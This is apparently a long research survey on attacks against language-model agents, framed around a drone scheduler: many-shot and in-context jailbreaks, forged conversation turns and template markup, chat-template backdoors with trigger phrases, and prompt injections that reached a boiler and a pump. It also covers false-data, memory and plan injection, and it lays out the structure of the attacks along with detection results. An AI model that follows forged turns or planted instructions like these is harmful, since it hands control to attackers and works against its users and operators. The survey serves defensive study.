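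They measured the effect with the negative log-likelihood of a harmful reply, which is lower when the model is more likely to give that reply. It fell roughly as a power law in the number of examples n:

negative log-likelihood ≈ C × n^(−α)

C and α depend on the model and the task. Suppose, for illustration, that α is 0.5 and the value is 4 with four examples. The value then halves each time the number of examples quadruples.

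| Examples | Negative log-likelihood | Probability of the harmful reply |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 2% |
| 16 | 2 | 14% |
| 64 | 1 | 37% |
| 256 | 0.5 | 61% |

The plain average in the regression account can't explain this gradual growth, because 256 identical labels have the same average as four. The growth makes more sense if the examples have to outweigh something the model learned before the prompt, in this case its training to refuse.

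Similar power laws appeared on ordinary question-answering tests, so the trend isn't limited to harmful requests. Schaeffer, a co-author, says that further training against the attack only raised the number of examples it needed, while a change to the prompt cut the attack's success rate from 61% to 2% in one case.

### Involuntary in-context learning

Newer models are much harder to sway with plain harmful examples. *Involuntary In-Context Learning* (Polyakov and Kuznetsov, 2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.4 with three harmless and three harmful examples. The model never complied when the examples were written as ordinary questions and answers. The attack success rate rose to 58% when the same examples were presented as an abstract exercise in working out a rule, in which a harmful answer was the one that fit.

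The attack's success rate rose from 0% with no harmful examples to 94% with five. Reordering the same examples moved the rate between 6% and 76%. Polyakov and Kuznetsov suggest that models resist the pattern less because its abstract framing looks unlike the requests they learn to refuse. That is plausible, but they tested only the model's replies, not its internal workings.

The paper's headline success rates need careful interpretation because they vary widely between tests. On GPT-5.4, the attack succeeded in all 50 attempts in one experiment, in 24% of 200 attempts on HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests, and in 1.7% of 172 attempts in a survey of ten models. The tests used different requests, and success depended heavily on the topic. On HarmBench, the attack succeeded in 75% of attempts for harassment and 2% for violence. But the 1.7% is still hard to explain, because the paper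 says the survey used its best version of the attack.

Adversa AI, the security company where both researchers work, followed up with *100 AI Models against IICL attack*. It covers 100 combinations of model and reasoning mode, where reasoning means working through a problem in writing before answering. No version of the attack ever worked on 36 of them, while at least one version worked every time on a similar number. All but one of the Claude models tested resisted completely, and Mistral's models nearly always complied.

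The overall rate was 39.4% with reasoning off and 9.2% with it on, though reasoning raised the rate for Tencent's models. Five older example-based attacks, including many-shot jailbreaking, succeeded only 1.1–6.7% of the time on the most vulnerable models.

These rates can't be used to estimate the risk to a scheduler, because the model hasn't been trained to refuse the false examples it would see there. Only the rules in the prompt and the model's knowledge of the task counteract those examples.

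### Ordinary decisions on newer models

Two studies from late 2026 show how much demonstrations affect current models on ordinary tasks, although neither used false ones. In one of them, *An Unexpected Robot Policy* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra controlled robots directly. One correct demonstration did not improve its overall results. On tasks where it had never succeeded unaided, it succeeded in 2 of 150 attempts after a demonstration in images and in none after one in text. One false demonstration might still have a larger effect, because it could make the model fail a task it normally gets right.

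Nguyen, Jiang and Kong (2026), in *Is a Description Worth a Thousand Demonstrations?*, ran a test that closely matches the worked example at the start. Models saw a few numbers drawn around a hidden mean and had to estimate it, which is regression with every x equal to 1. Some prompts also described where the mean probably lay. The best possible estimate is then

(c × m + n × ȳ) / (c + n)

where m is the mean given in the description, ȳ is the average of the n demonstrations, and c is the number of demonstrations that the description is worth. This adds the prior knowledge that the simple formula lacks.

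Suppose the true mean is 500 and there are four demonstrations, three of 500 and a false one of 900, so their mean ȳ is 600. Without a description, a model that treated every demonstration as accurate would answer 600. With an accurate description that carries as much weight as 36 demonstrations, it would answer (36 × 500 + 4 × 600)/40 = 510. A precise instruction can therefore remove most of the error caused by a false example, as long as the model gives the instruction its proper weight.

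GPT-6 Sol, Claude Opus 4.6 and two smaller models came close to the best possible estimate with reasoning on. When reasoning was off, all five models tested got less than a third of the value out of the most precise descriptions. Turning reasoning off to get faster decisions therefore probably gives false demonstrations more influence, though that would need a direct test.

Nguyen and colleagues also told three models that the description had a 10% chance of being wrong. With reasoning on, all three relied on the description less when the demonstrations contradicted it. This is the right response when nobody has tampered with the demonstrations, but someone who controls enough of them could exploit it to make a model discount a true instruction.

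## How do forged conversation turns mislead a model?

An attacker forges a conversation turn by imitating the markup of the chat template, which misleads the model about who wrote the text. The turn's content also biases the model, as the content of a false demonstration does.

The model receives a chat as one long sequence of tokens (words and word fragments), with the template's markers between the messages. Meng, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Dialogue Injection Attack*, compare exploiting this format to SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into a web form and the database runs them.

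### How data can pass for conversation

Suppose the drone scheduler asks a weather service for the wind speed, and an attacker can add a comment to the reply. The model then receives these parts in order:

| Part of the text | Who wrote it | What it appears to be |
|---|---|---|
| Real marker that opens a tool result | Operator's software | Start of the weather data |
| Wind speed | Weather service | Weather data |
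| Imitation markers that close the tool result and open an answer | Attacker | End of the weather data |
| A statement that sensor C comes first | Attacker | The model's own earlier answer |
| Imitation markers that close the answer and open a user's turn | Attacker | Start of a new message |
| A request to keep to that order | Attacker | A request from the operator |

If the model accepts the imitation markers as real, it treats text in a weather report as a completed exchange with a user. It may then stick to the forged answer as if it had already made that decision, much as it continues a pattern of demonstrations. The forged request influences the model because developers train models to prioritize users' requests over anything in tool data.

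Real markers should be easy to tell from imitations because most modern templates build them from reserved tokens, which have their own ID numbers in the model's vocabulary. If message text can never produce those IDs, the model only has to find the last real marker and read the role next to it.

*Understanding and Mitigating Role Spoofing in LLMs* (Edelman, Edelman and colleagues, 2026) found that models usually relied on a mixture of markers and content when asked whether a passage came from a tool. Gemini 3.6 Flash was rarely misled by content but was misled by imitation markers, while GPT-5.4 was more easily misled by content. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (2026) found that writing style outweighs role markers when the two conflict.

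### The Dialogue Injection Attack

Meng and colleagues used forged turns to jailbreak chatbots. An attacker with access to a chat API, the interface software uses to call a model, can supply false earlier answers because the caller normally sends the whole conversation with each request. On a chat website, the attacker has to type text that imitates the template's markers, and so needs to know the template. Meng and colleagues mixed two candidate templates in a test message and could tell which one a model used, with about 90% accuracy in ten queries.

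DIA-I, the first of two attack designs, forges the opening of a compliant answer and asks the model to continue it. DIA-II asks the model to swap words in a harmless sentence, which turns it into a harmful request, and then to answer that request. DIA-II uses the researchers' finding that two Llama models were more likely to begin a harmful answer after a stretch of harmless text.

With one attempt per request, DIA-I succeeded 90.6% of the time on Gemma-2-9B but never on Llama-3.1-8B. DIA-II succeeded 28.7% of the time on Gemma-2-9B, 65.4% on Llama-3.1-8B and 52.8% on GPT-4o. With ten attempts and a reworded request after each failure, the attack reached 89% on Llama-3.1-8B and 82% on GPT-4o. These rates describe models from 2024, and they depend on the classifier used to judge success. A second safety classifier put DIA-II's single-attempt rate on GPT-4o at 73.9%.

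It is hard to say how much of this success came from the forged turns alone, because both designs include other tricks, such as a replacement system message and a forged poor answer followed by criticism and a request for a better one. Removing the poor answer and the follow-up request cut DIA-II's success rate from 46.7% to 11.3% on Llama-2-7B, but only from 60.2% to 55.4% on Llama-3-8B.

Improved few-shot jailbreaking, a method from 2024, put template markers inside harmful demonstrations to make them look more like real past exchanges. It targeted models such as Llama 2 and Llama 3 and is also outdated.

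The API version is more worrying for a scheduler. If the scheduler's software stores past decisions as conversation turns, someone who can write to that store can forge the model's earlier answers without imitating any markup. The template then wraps the forgery in real markers, so a filter that looks for fake ones would find nothing.

### Phantom

*Automating Agent Hijacking via Structural Template Injection* (Deng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) presents Phantom, a system for attacking agents (models that use tools) even when their templates are secret. The attacker plants text in something the agent will read, such as a web page or an email. As in the weather example, the text ends the tool result early and adds a forged answer and a forged request. Phantom searches for the markup that makes this attack work best.

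Deng and colleagues started with 78 published templates, used language models to rewrite them into 3,833 variants, and then made small character changes to produce more than 20,000. A small neural network converted each template into a short list of numbers, giving similar templates similar numbers. This let them use Bayesian optimisation, a method that picks each new trial based on the results so far.

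Phantom can also score a template with a harmless test that takes little compute. The model has to number its replies, and the template inserts a forged second reply after the model's first. If the model labels its next reply "3", it has counted the forged reply as its own.

On AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office, travel, messaging and banking tasks, Phantom succeeded 79.8% of the time on average across seven closed models and the open DeepSeek-V3.2, compared with 39.9% for a planted instruction in plain language. The gap was widest on Gemini 3 Flash, where the plain instruction succeeded 3.5% of the time and Phantom 90.7%. Phantom's lowest success rate was 38.8%, on Gemini 2.5 Flash.

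These figures don't show that one template transfers from model to model, because Phantom queries its target during the search. It also seems to choose templates using the same tasks it is scored on, which would inflate the result. Deng and colleagues' simpler baseline, which used a fixed public template, usually from an open model related to the target, is better evidence of transfer. It averaged 54.1%.

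*ChatInject* (Chang, Jun and Lee, 2025) tested transfer more directly on InjecAgent, another benchmark for tool-using agents. Wrapping a planted instruction in the open Qwen-3 model's markup raised the attack's success rate from 9.6% to 31.7% on GPT-4o, from 2.3% to 29.8% on Grok-3 and from 1.4% to 27.4% on Gemini 2.5 Pro. Several other templates made the attack on GPT-4o less effective than plain text.

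Phantom also worked outside benchmarks. Deng and colleagues tested 942 commercial agents and found about 70 vulnerabilities. In one case, text in the comments under a public web page gave them control of a cloud desktop.

### Does attention shift to the forged turns?

Deng and colleagues measured how much attention Qwen3-8B gave to the attack and to the user's request while they altered the forged markup.

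| Change to the forged markup | Probability of the attacker's tool call | Attention to attack | Attention to user's request |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100.00% | 10.82 | 6.87 |
| Markers split into single characters | 99.99% | 6.22 | 5.67 |
| Brackets replaced by web codes | 46.29% | 4.89 | 6.47 |
| Brackets removed | 0.05% | 6.36 | 8.65 |
| All markup removed | 0.00% | 5.97 | 9.48 |

The intact markup drew attention away from the user and towards the attack, but attention to the attack doesn't by itself explain its success. The attack received slightly more attention with its brackets removed than with its markers split, yet its probability of success was almost zero with the brackets removed and almost 100% with the markers split. Deng and colleagues selected cases in which Phantom had worked and a plain injection had failed, so the top and bottom rows were bound to look very different.

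They concluded from the second row that the attack depends on text that looks like a tag, whether or not it contains reserved tokens. If so, keeping reserved tokens out of the data would be nearly useless, but a later study found otherwise.

### What escaping reserved tokens prevents

When data contains the characters of a real marker, the tokenizer, which converts text into tokens, can turn them into either the reserved token or ordinary word fragments, and the text looks identical in both cases. Escaping forces the tokenizer to use ordinary fragments.

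Zhan, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Same Bytes, Different Authority*, compared the two on InjecAgent. They added the same number of extra tokens to both versions, so prompt length couldn't explain the difference. These are the attack success rates for instructions to call a harmful tool:

| Model | Reserved tokens | Escaped |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 97.8% | 39.7% |
| GLM-4.5 | 71.1% | 11.1% |
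| Seed-OSS-36B | 84.8% | 26.2% |
| Qwen3-8B | 83.4% | 75.3% |

When Qwen3-8B reasoned before acting, escaping did little because the model could still recognise the forged turn from its wording. With reasoning off, the effect of escaping grew from 8 to 50 percentage points. Zhan and colleagues also repeated the single-character split on this model, and it reduced the attack's success rate by 54 points. The earlier test did not show this effect because its probabilities were saturated near 100%.

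Many systems don't fully escape their markers. *Nameless Tokenization* (Yang, Jang and Lim, 2026) audited 256 tokenizers for open chat models and found that, by default, all of them let message text produce reserved tokens. With the usual protective setting on, 56.6% still did. That setting covers only tokens the publisher has declared special, and publishers often leave out the ones that mark tool calls and tool results, which in a physical system may be the markers around telemetry.

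Yang and colleagues' own method removes the link between text and reserved tokens, so no message can produce a reserved token, but markers that look like those tokens still work. When the system message contained only a task description, an instruction in a forged user turn succeeded 99.9% of the time without this protection and 92.8% with it. An instruction without any markers succeeded 62.4% of the time.

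The protection helped more when the system message also told the model to treat the user's message as data. On Llama-3.1-8B, that instruction almost stopped plain injections, but forged turns still succeeded 98.3% of the time. Adding the protection cut this to 50.0%. However, it made forged system messages more effective, raising their average success rate from 46.9% to 68.0% across the models tested with only a task description.

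Attackers can also adapt to escaping by spelling the markers differently. Zhan and colleagues tried more than 100 alternative spellings per model and came within 1.6 to 12.2 points of the success rate they got when markers were not escaped. On three of the four models, the best alternative replaced each marker with an ordinary token that has a similar internal representation. *MetaBreak* (2025) used the same substitution for jailbreaks.

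### Newer models and physical systems

Lookalike markers remain effective against recent closed models. Edelman and colleagues tested them on AgentDojo's office tasks. Models refuse some malicious requests no matter who sends them, so the researchers also had the real user make the same requests for comparison. GPT-5.4 carried out 49.8% of the requests when the user made them and 47.8% when they came from a forged turn in a tool result. Claude Opus 5 carried out 28.6% and 29.7%. The gap was larger for Claude Sonnet 5, which carried out 65.5% and 43.2%.

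They also built a simpler test with ordinary tasks in banking, document editing, calendars, email and climate control. Forged turns succeeded more than 95% of the time on every model except Gemini 3.1 Pro, where the rate was 72.5%. None of these studies tested forged turns on a real physical system, and the simulated climate control came closest.

The attacker in these tests could insert any text, unfiltered, into a tool result. Telemetry often gives an attacker less freedom. A forged turn won't fit in a queue-length field if the software accepts only a number there, but it could fit in an alarm description or an operator's note.

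### When the template itself is malicious

Someone who distributes a model can alter its template instead of imitating it. With open-weight models, the template is a small program, often stored in the same file as the weights, that assembles the model's input at every call. Many people download compressed copies of models from third parties, who could change this program before sharing the file.

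Fogel, Hofman and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates*, altered a chat template by adding fewer than ten lines. If the user's latest message contains a trigger phrase, the altered template inserts a hidden instruction at the top of the system message. Otherwise, it produces the same prompt as the original. The attacker doesn't need to change the weights or get into the victim's network, but the victim has to download the file and use its bundled template.

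In one test, the trigger was "please answer precisely" and the hidden instruction was to give plausible but wrong answers. Average accuracy on factual questions fell from 89.6% to 14.8% across 18 models. The trigger alone, or the altered template without it, changed accuracy by less than two percentage points on average. In another test, a shopping agent sent the buyer's card details to the attacker in all four triggered runs and then completed the purchase as normal.

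Escaping can't stop this attack, because the template inserts the real markers. Defences that add warnings or delimiters to the prompt also helped little. One reduced the attack's success rate on Mistral-8B from 83.0% to 36.2%, but the agent then failed all of its normal tasks. The security scans at Hugging Face, the largest site for sharing open models, did not flag the altered files.

This attack targets small downloadable models like the one in Homaei's drone swarm, though Fogel and colleagues didn't test it on physical equipment. If a scheduler's software sends the whole prompt as one user message, words in the telemetry count as the user's words, so the trigger phrase in the telemetry might set off the hidden instruction without anyone typing it.

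An operator can check for the attack by comparing the bundled template with the one the original developer published. The comparison would expose the extra lines, but it would also flag harmless changes that many organisations make to their templates.

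## How do these attacks differ from standard prompt injection?

A forged conversation turn usually carries an instruction, so it is a disguised form of standard prompt injection. A false scheduling example or a false queue length can do damage without containing any instruction. This difference changes what access the attacker needs, what the operator sees afterwards and what a filter could catch. By contrast, in two demonstrations from 2025, a planted instruction reached equipment.

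### Planted instructions that reached equipment

*Invitation Is All You Need!* (Nassi, Cohen and Yair, 2025) describes attacks on Google's Gemini-powered assistants. The attacker sends the victim an email or a calendar invitation with an instruction in its subject line. The attack starts only when the victim asks the assistant about their messages or meetings. The assistant then reads the planted text with the rest, and the instruction can call on any tool the assistant has. In the researchers' own homes, the attacks controlled windows, a boiler and lights. Other attacks deleted calendar events, leaked emails and streamed video of the victim.

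The attacker needed only an email address, not special hardware or access to the model. Nassi and colleagues rated the safety impact of starting a boiler as moderate and that of opening a window as severe, because a burglar could climb in. They reported the attacks to Google in February 2025. Google called the techniques "theoretical" in its reply, although the researchers had filmed all 14 of their scenarios. Google also listed new defences, including user confirmation for sensitive actions and classifiers that look for injected instructions. The assistants ran on models such as Gemini 1.5 Pro and 2.0 Flash, so the results apply to an older system without those defences.

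In a smaller, industrial case, the blogger veganmosfet connected Claude Sonnet 4 to a mock-up of Siemens WinCC, software that supervises and controls industrial plant (*From Prompt to Plant Shutdown*, 2025). The user asked Claude to summarise a PDF attached to an email. The PDF contained a visible request for a pay rise and, below it in white-on-white text, an encoded instruction to switch on a pump. Claude summarised the letter and also set the pump value.

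The demonstration did not run a real pump, and the factory damage described in the post is fictional. The user in that scenario had also set the tool's confirmation prompt to "always accept", which removed the only check between the model and the plant. Still, the demonstration used an ordinary office task and a connector that anyone could download.

In both cases, the harmful action was unrelated to the user's request, which helps a defender. Summarising a letter never requires running a pump, so a gate that blocked all equipment commands during office tasks would have stopped the attack without decoding the hidden sentence.

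### Four attacks compared

| | Standard prompt injection | Jailbreak | False demonstrations or history | False data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the attacker writes | An instruction, such as an order to start a pump | A forbidden request, often inside a disguise | Worked examples or past decisions that set a bad pattern | A wrong reading, status or record |
| Access needed | Any text the model will read, such as an email or a web page | Usually just the normal input box | The store of examples or memory, or the feedback that fills it | A sensor, the link that carries its reports, or a record the model consults |
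| Is the user's task replaced? | Yes, or the attacker's task runs alongside it | Usually not, because the user is the attacker | No, but the model does it badly | No, and the model may reason correctly from the false facts |
| What the output looks like | An action the user never asked for | Content the model should have refused | An ordinary decision that happens to be poor | An ordinary decision that fits the data shown |
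| What a detector could notice | Command-like wording, or an action outside the task | A forbidden subject, or an odd framing | An example that conflicts with the rules or with other examples | A conflict with another measurement or with a physical limit |

A real attack can combine features from several columns. Forged turns often add a false history to an instruction, and the false scheduling example in Emami's drone study came with a short instruction to prioritise bad channels.

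The table also shows a trade-off between access and stealth. Standard injection needs the least access but leaves the clearest traces. False data leaves few traces in the text, but the attacker has to reach a sensor, a network link or a trusted record. An attacker who can only send emails would need to gain that access before switching to false data.

### Is the drone attack a jailbreak?

Emami and colleagues call their attack a jailbreak, but it doesn't fit their own definition. They define a jailbreak as getting past a model's safety filters to produce restricted outputs, and no filter restricts a schedule that starts with sensor Z. That schedule would be correct if Z had the fullest queue and a good channel.

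One way to test the label is to imagine the operator openly asking for the same output. A model trained to refuse weapons instructions should refuse them whoever asks. But if the drone's operator typed "visit Z first", the model would rightly comply. The schedule is harmful only because it is wrong for the current queues and channels.

The roles don't fit the term "jailbreak" either. In a typical jailbreak, the user is the attacker and the model's developer wants to stop them, but in the drone study the operator is the victim. Emami and colleagues still call the attack a jailbreak in their follow-up, although they describe it as altering the task description to raise network cost.

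Mislabelling the attack can lead an engineer to choose the wrong defence. An engineer who thinks the scheduler has a jailbreak problem might buy a filter for harmful content or choose a model with stricter refusal training, but neither is designed to flag sensor Z. Calling the attack a "false demonstration" can lead to more useful questions, such as who can write to the example store and whether each example obeys the scheduling rules.

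The term "prompt injection" fits these attacks somewhat better. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes it as untrusted input manipulating a model because the model doesn't separate inputs by level of trust. The survey excludes papers on jailbreaking. A demonstration supplied by an outsider would count under this broad description, even with its short instruction removed, but many researchers use a narrower one.

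### Does false data count as prompt injection?

Everyone in this debate would call a hidden order to switch on a pump prompt injection. They disagree about a false number.

*The Devil is in the Context* (Chang, Nikolić and colleagues, 2026) classifies attacks along nine dimensions, but every attack it classifies is an injected instruction. It considers the instruction together with the user's task and the surrounding system, because the same sentence can be harmless in one setting and hostile in another. For example, a sentence in a document that asks the reader to send a finished report to a certain address is part of the content if the user wanted a summary, but a legitimate command if the user told the agent to follow the document.

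This scheme covers some subtle attacks, such as an injected instruction that stays on the user's topic, leaves the user's task intact and changes only what goes into a tool call. But it has no category for a queue length altered from 38 to 3, because the altered number contains no instruction.

*Beyond Instruction Override* (Zhang, Bertran and colleagues, 2026) defines planted content as prompt injection if it tries to influence a decision that its source has no authority to make, whether it reads as an order or as a fact. In the paper's main example, an agent settles a dispute between a buyer and a seller. The user has told the agent to take the refund amount from the platform's order record, which authorises $899.99, but the buyer's evidence puts the amount at $1,074.99. The buyer's claim is an injection because the buyer has no authority over the amount. If the user had asked only why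 the buyer wanted a refund, a lie about damage would be misinformation rather than injection, because the buyer is the proper source for those reasons.

This test separates similar-looking attacks on the drone. A sensor has the authority to report its own queue length, so a hacked sensor that reports 3 packets instead of 38 is spreading misinformation. If its status report also stated that the schedule should favour weak channels, that would be injection, because sensors don't set scheduling rules. An attack that rewrites an uncompromised sensor's report in transit, as in Homaei's swarm experiments, is harder to classify. The text appears to come from a source with authority, and Zhang and colleagues assume an attacker who can't alter other people's data.

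*Prompt Injection Through Forensic Evidence* (Breitinger, Gruber and colleagues, 2026) classifies attacks by their effect on the reader. It covers models that help investigators search seized devices, where the suspect may have written much of what the model reads. The paper calls a false claim that the reader believes "modification" and reserves "injection" for content that acts on the reader, such as an instruction it follows. The same text can be either, depending on the reader. For example, a device might contain a note that a file has been verified as irrelevant. A human examiner would treat the note as a claim to check, while a model might take it as an order to skip the file.

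Their experiment shows how hard it can be to separate the two. They planted a note containing a false claim that two photographs of rhinoceroses showed triceratopses, and an instruction to disregard the rhinoceros label. A small open model, Gemma-4-12B, then told the examiner that the case held no pictures classified as rhinos, although it mentioned the note. The model couldn't look at the photographs because its tools returned every file as text. This was a single run, and because the note contained both a claim and an instruction, the result doesn't show which one worked.

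*AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian, 2026) analyzes prompt injection using contextual integrity, a theory of privacy that judges a flow of information by its sender, receiver, subject, type and the conditions under which it may be shared. On this account, an attacker succeeds by misrepresenting one of these. For example, an email might request a refund and say that the head of department has approved it, which is dangerous if the approval is false. The paper rejects the idea that prompt injection is mainly about instructions hidden in data.

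The meaning of a security claim depends on how prompt injection is defined. As Breitinger and colleagues point out, a detector built to find instructions can't detect a false claim that contains none, so a product that "blocks prompt injection" may never have been tested against an attack from the last column of the table. The authority test is probably the most useful for engineers, because they can write down which source may set each field and enforce those rules in software. The test doesn't help when a source sends false information that it has the authority to report. Detecting this requires independent evidence, such as a second sensor.

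### Tampering with a task instead of replacing it

Zhang and colleagues turned their definition into a benchmark of 90 cases in three simulated settings: a company's office assistant, a bot that maintains a software repository, and an agent that settles marketplace disputes. In each case, the user specifies which source settles a decision, and the attacker controls some other text that the agent has to read. The attacker never introduces a separate task. The attack succeeds if the agent gets part of the user's own task wrong in a specific, harmful way, such as refunding too much or granting someone too much access.

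The researchers then varied the reason the planted text gave for the harmful outcome. A decision depends on a goal, a rule for choosing, the expected consequences, the available actions, the meaning of what the agent observes, and the current state of the world. An attack can target any of these. The benchmark has 1,343 single-target attacks, with up to three versions of each attack per case. The table gives the average success rates for five models, first without a defence and then with one that tries to detect and remove injected text.

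| What the attack targets | Example in the refund case | No defence | Detection and removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objective | An order to refund $1,074.99 | 15.0% | 2.4% |
| Decision rules | A false policy that adds $175 for repairs | 21.2% | 5.4% |
| Consequences | A warning that a smaller refund will cause a chargeback | 13.7% | 2.7% |
| Available actions | A claim that the system can't process a smaller amount | 19.0% | 3.9% |
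| Meaning of observations | A claim that $899.99 leaves out the repair allowance | 12.4% | 9.5% |
| Current state | A claim that the authorised total is $1,074.99 | 18.6% | 12.1% |

Attacks on the objective are the closest to standard prompt injection. On average, they succeeded less often than attacks on decision rules, available actions and the current state. Only the gap for decision rules is statistically clear, at 6.2 percentage points (95% interval 2.0 to 10.4). The gaps for available actions and the current state were about 4 points each, and their intervals included zero.

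Part of the uncertainty comes from averaging over different cases for each kind of attack, because some cases didn't support all six. In the 37 cases that did, attacks on the current state succeeded 21.8% of the time and attacks on the objective 9.4%, the lowest rate of the six. The pattern also varied by setting. For the office assistant, attacks on the objective succeeded more often than attacks on the state (19.2% against 10.7%).

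The comparison between harm in a discrete value and harm in free text is probably the most relevant to physical systems, where a sensor ID or a valve setting is a discrete value. When the attack changed a value such as an amount, a recipient or a permission, false claims about the state succeeded 23.3% of the time and direct orders 9.4%. When the harm was in text the agent wrote, such as the body of an email, direct orders succeeded more often, at 22.9% against 12.7% for false claims. The benchmark contains no physical equipment, though, so these results are only weak evidence of what a scheduler would do.

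One marketplace case shows the difference. A buyer had measured a used camera's burst rate at well below the advertised speed, which entitled them to a refund. When the seller's evidence included a directive to deny the refund, none of the five models obeyed. When it instead included an invented report claiming that the manufacturer's service centre had found the camera in perfect order, three of the five denied the refund. A longer text that attacked the buyer's test methods from several angles fooled none of them.

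The models were also less likely to recognise false facts as an attack. Zhang and colleagues examined Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GLM-5 with no defence in place. In runs where the model considered an attack on the objective and rejected it, Sonnet 4.5 called the text manipulative 69.2% of the time and GLM-5 did so 37.5% of the time. Both models did this least often for attacks on the state or on the meaning of observations. An operator who relies on the model to report attacks would therefore be less likely to learn of the ones that look most like data.

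Detection had the same weakness. For these two models, the defence completely removed 78–85% of the attacks on the objective but only 26–34% of those on observations and state. Rewriting the attacks to evade a similar detector didn't eliminate this difference, so the original wording isn't the only cause.

Restricting which tools an agent may use and how it may use them barely helped, reducing the average attack success rate from 17.0% to 15.4%. The agent has to issue a refund anyway, so a rule that permits refunds also permits one for the wrong amount. A drone scheduler has the same problem because its job is to choose a sensor. The pump attack would have been much easier to block this way.

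The strictest defence tested, CaMeL, tracks where each value came from and accepts important ones only from trusted fields. It cut attack success to 1.3%, but it also cut the agent's completion of normal tasks from 95.3% to 13.3%. Wang and colleagues had already warned that many defences look effective because the usual benchmarks contain few tasks in which the agent must act on information it reads during the task. Scheduling is one such task, because a scheduler must act on its telemetry.

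Attack success rates ranged from 11.1% against Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 23.2% against DeepSeek V3.1. Newer models may resist more attacks, but in every case the agent had a trustworthy record that contradicted the attacker, and the user's request specified which source to rely on. When the agents resisted an attack, they nearly always cited that source. A scheduler whose only feed was falsified would have no such record, so it could be easier to mislead.

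### A detector that reads only the message

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian tested detectors on 4,200 pairs of emails to an assistant that could send replies. The emails in each pair differed in only one clause. One version claimed authority the user hadn't granted, for instance by saying that company policy had already authorised the assistant to send acknowledgements. The other said only that an automated reply would be fine. Neither used stock attack phrases such as "ignore all instructions".

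Meta's Prompt Guard 2 classifier scored an AUROC of 0.59 on these emails, and its predecessor, Prompt Guard, scored 0.43. AUROC is the probability that a detector scores a randomly chosen attack higher than a randomly chosen harmless message, so guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gives 1.

The low scores are unsurprising, because Meta trained the classifiers to find injection phrases and the emails had none. The classifiers also saw only the email, without the user's request, and nothing in the email shows whether the claimed authority is real. The test is good evidence that this type of detector can't judge false context, but it doesn't show that the classifiers fail to find injection phrases.

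Comparison with neutral emails weakens the evidence that the false claims worked. When the user had asked only for a summary, Llama-3.3-70B wrongly replied to 54.0% of the emails that claimed authority and 49.8% of the neutral ones. The model often exceeded its instructions even without a false claim, and adding one raised the rate by only about four percentage points. A version of the model with extra training against prompt injection did worse, replying to 88.2% and 85.1% respectively.

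Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian built an automated attacker that kept revising the false context it presented to an email assistant. It succeeded 96.7% of the time, compared with less than 1% for a fixed set of attacks. Results from fixed attacks can therefore make a system look much safer than it is.

The title of their paper comes from an informal impossibility argument:

1. For any action that a policy sometimes allows, there is some context in which the action would be appropriate.
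2. An attacker can describe that context falsely.
3. If the agent can't check the description, it can't distinguish the false version from a true one.
4. The agent must therefore either accept both and sometimes be fooled, or reject both and sometimes block a legitimate request.

The argument depends heavily on the third step. An email assistant often cannot check whether a manager approved something, but a drone operator may be able to compare a sensor's reported queue with the number of packets received at the last visit. The argument barely applies to systems that can make such a check before they act, but it applies fully when nobody can verify the claim in time.

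### Corrupted memory in web agents

If a model treats its own history as more reliable than a web page, an attack placed in that history should be harder to resist. Patlan, Hebbar and colleagues (2025), in *Context manipulation attacks*, tested this on two web-browsing agents, Browser-use and Agent-E. They write the agent's context as

c = (p, d, k, h)

where p is the user's prompts, d the outside data, k the fixed knowledge and h the history. An attack adds some text, δ, to one of these parts:

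standard prompt injection: (p, d + δ, k, h)

memory injection: (p, d, k, h + δ)

Agent-E doesn't carry its history between sessions, but it writes a plan for each task and keeps consulting it. The attacker added false steps to this plan, which the researchers call plan injection.

The attacker's goal was to make the agent send the user's name, address and date of birth to an outside site. With no defences, both kinds of attack succeeded more than 80% of the time. The researchers then added safety guidelines to the system prompt and put tags around web content to mark it as data. These defences sharply reduced the success rate of standard injection against Agent-E, but plan injection still reached 46%. Memory injection against Browser-use reached 63%.

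Those rates are for the most carefully written attacks, which linked the user's task to the theft through plausible steps. If the user wanted a recipe, the false plan might search for restaurants that serve the dish, look up the user's address to find the nearest one, and then send the address away. On Browser-use, the success rate fell to 31% when the attack only matched the user's topic and to 19% when it was unrelated to the task.

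The comparison favours memory and plan injection in that the researchers gave the attacker write access to the memory or the plan, while standard injection needs only a web page. The tags unsurprisingly did nothing for text stored elsewhere, because they protected only web content. The false plan steps were still instructions, so the study shows that an agent is more likely to follow an instruction stored in a place it trusts. This differs from the effect of a false example or a false reading. Both agents used GPT-4o, a 2024 model, so the percentages are now mainly of historical interest.

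A second result from the same study is more relevant to scheduling. False plan steps that matched the user's topic changed Agent-E's answers to opinion questions 94.7% of the time, but its answers to factual questions only 18.7% of the time. A model can reject a false answer about which country has the largest population if it learned the correct one in training, but it has no comparable fact to use when asked for the most influential technology product. Many operating decisions fall between these two kinds of question because they require weighing several goals and have more than one defensible answer.

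### When false claims don't work

The strongest contrary evidence comes from software security. *LLM Code Reviewers Are Harder to Fool Than You Think* (Thornton, 2026) tested eight models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2, as code reviewers. The models reviewed 100 short programs, each with one known security flaw and added comments designed to hide it. Some comments claimed that a security team had already approved the code, and others cited real standards to support a false safety argument.

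The comments made no statistically significant difference to any of the eight models. The change in detection rate ranged from a 5% fall to a 4% rise, and differences that large would arise by chance more than a fifth of the time. This held for both the commercial models, which found 89–96% of the flaws in code without comments, and the open ones, which found 53–72%. Removing all comments made the weaker models worse at finding flaws, so they weren't ignoring comments.

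Thornton suggests that the task protects the model because the flaw is visible in the code. He contrasts this with scientific peer review, which is a matter of judgement and where earlier research found that planted instructions could push scores to the maximum. This contrast fits the difference between factual and opinion questions in the web-agent study.

The result is limited because Thornton didn't revise the comments after seeing how a model responded, and the automated email attacker shows how much revision can matter. The most elaborate comments also appeared in only 30 of the programs. A nonsignificant result doesn't rule out a small effect, and a real fall of 5% would matter to someone who reviews thousands of programs.

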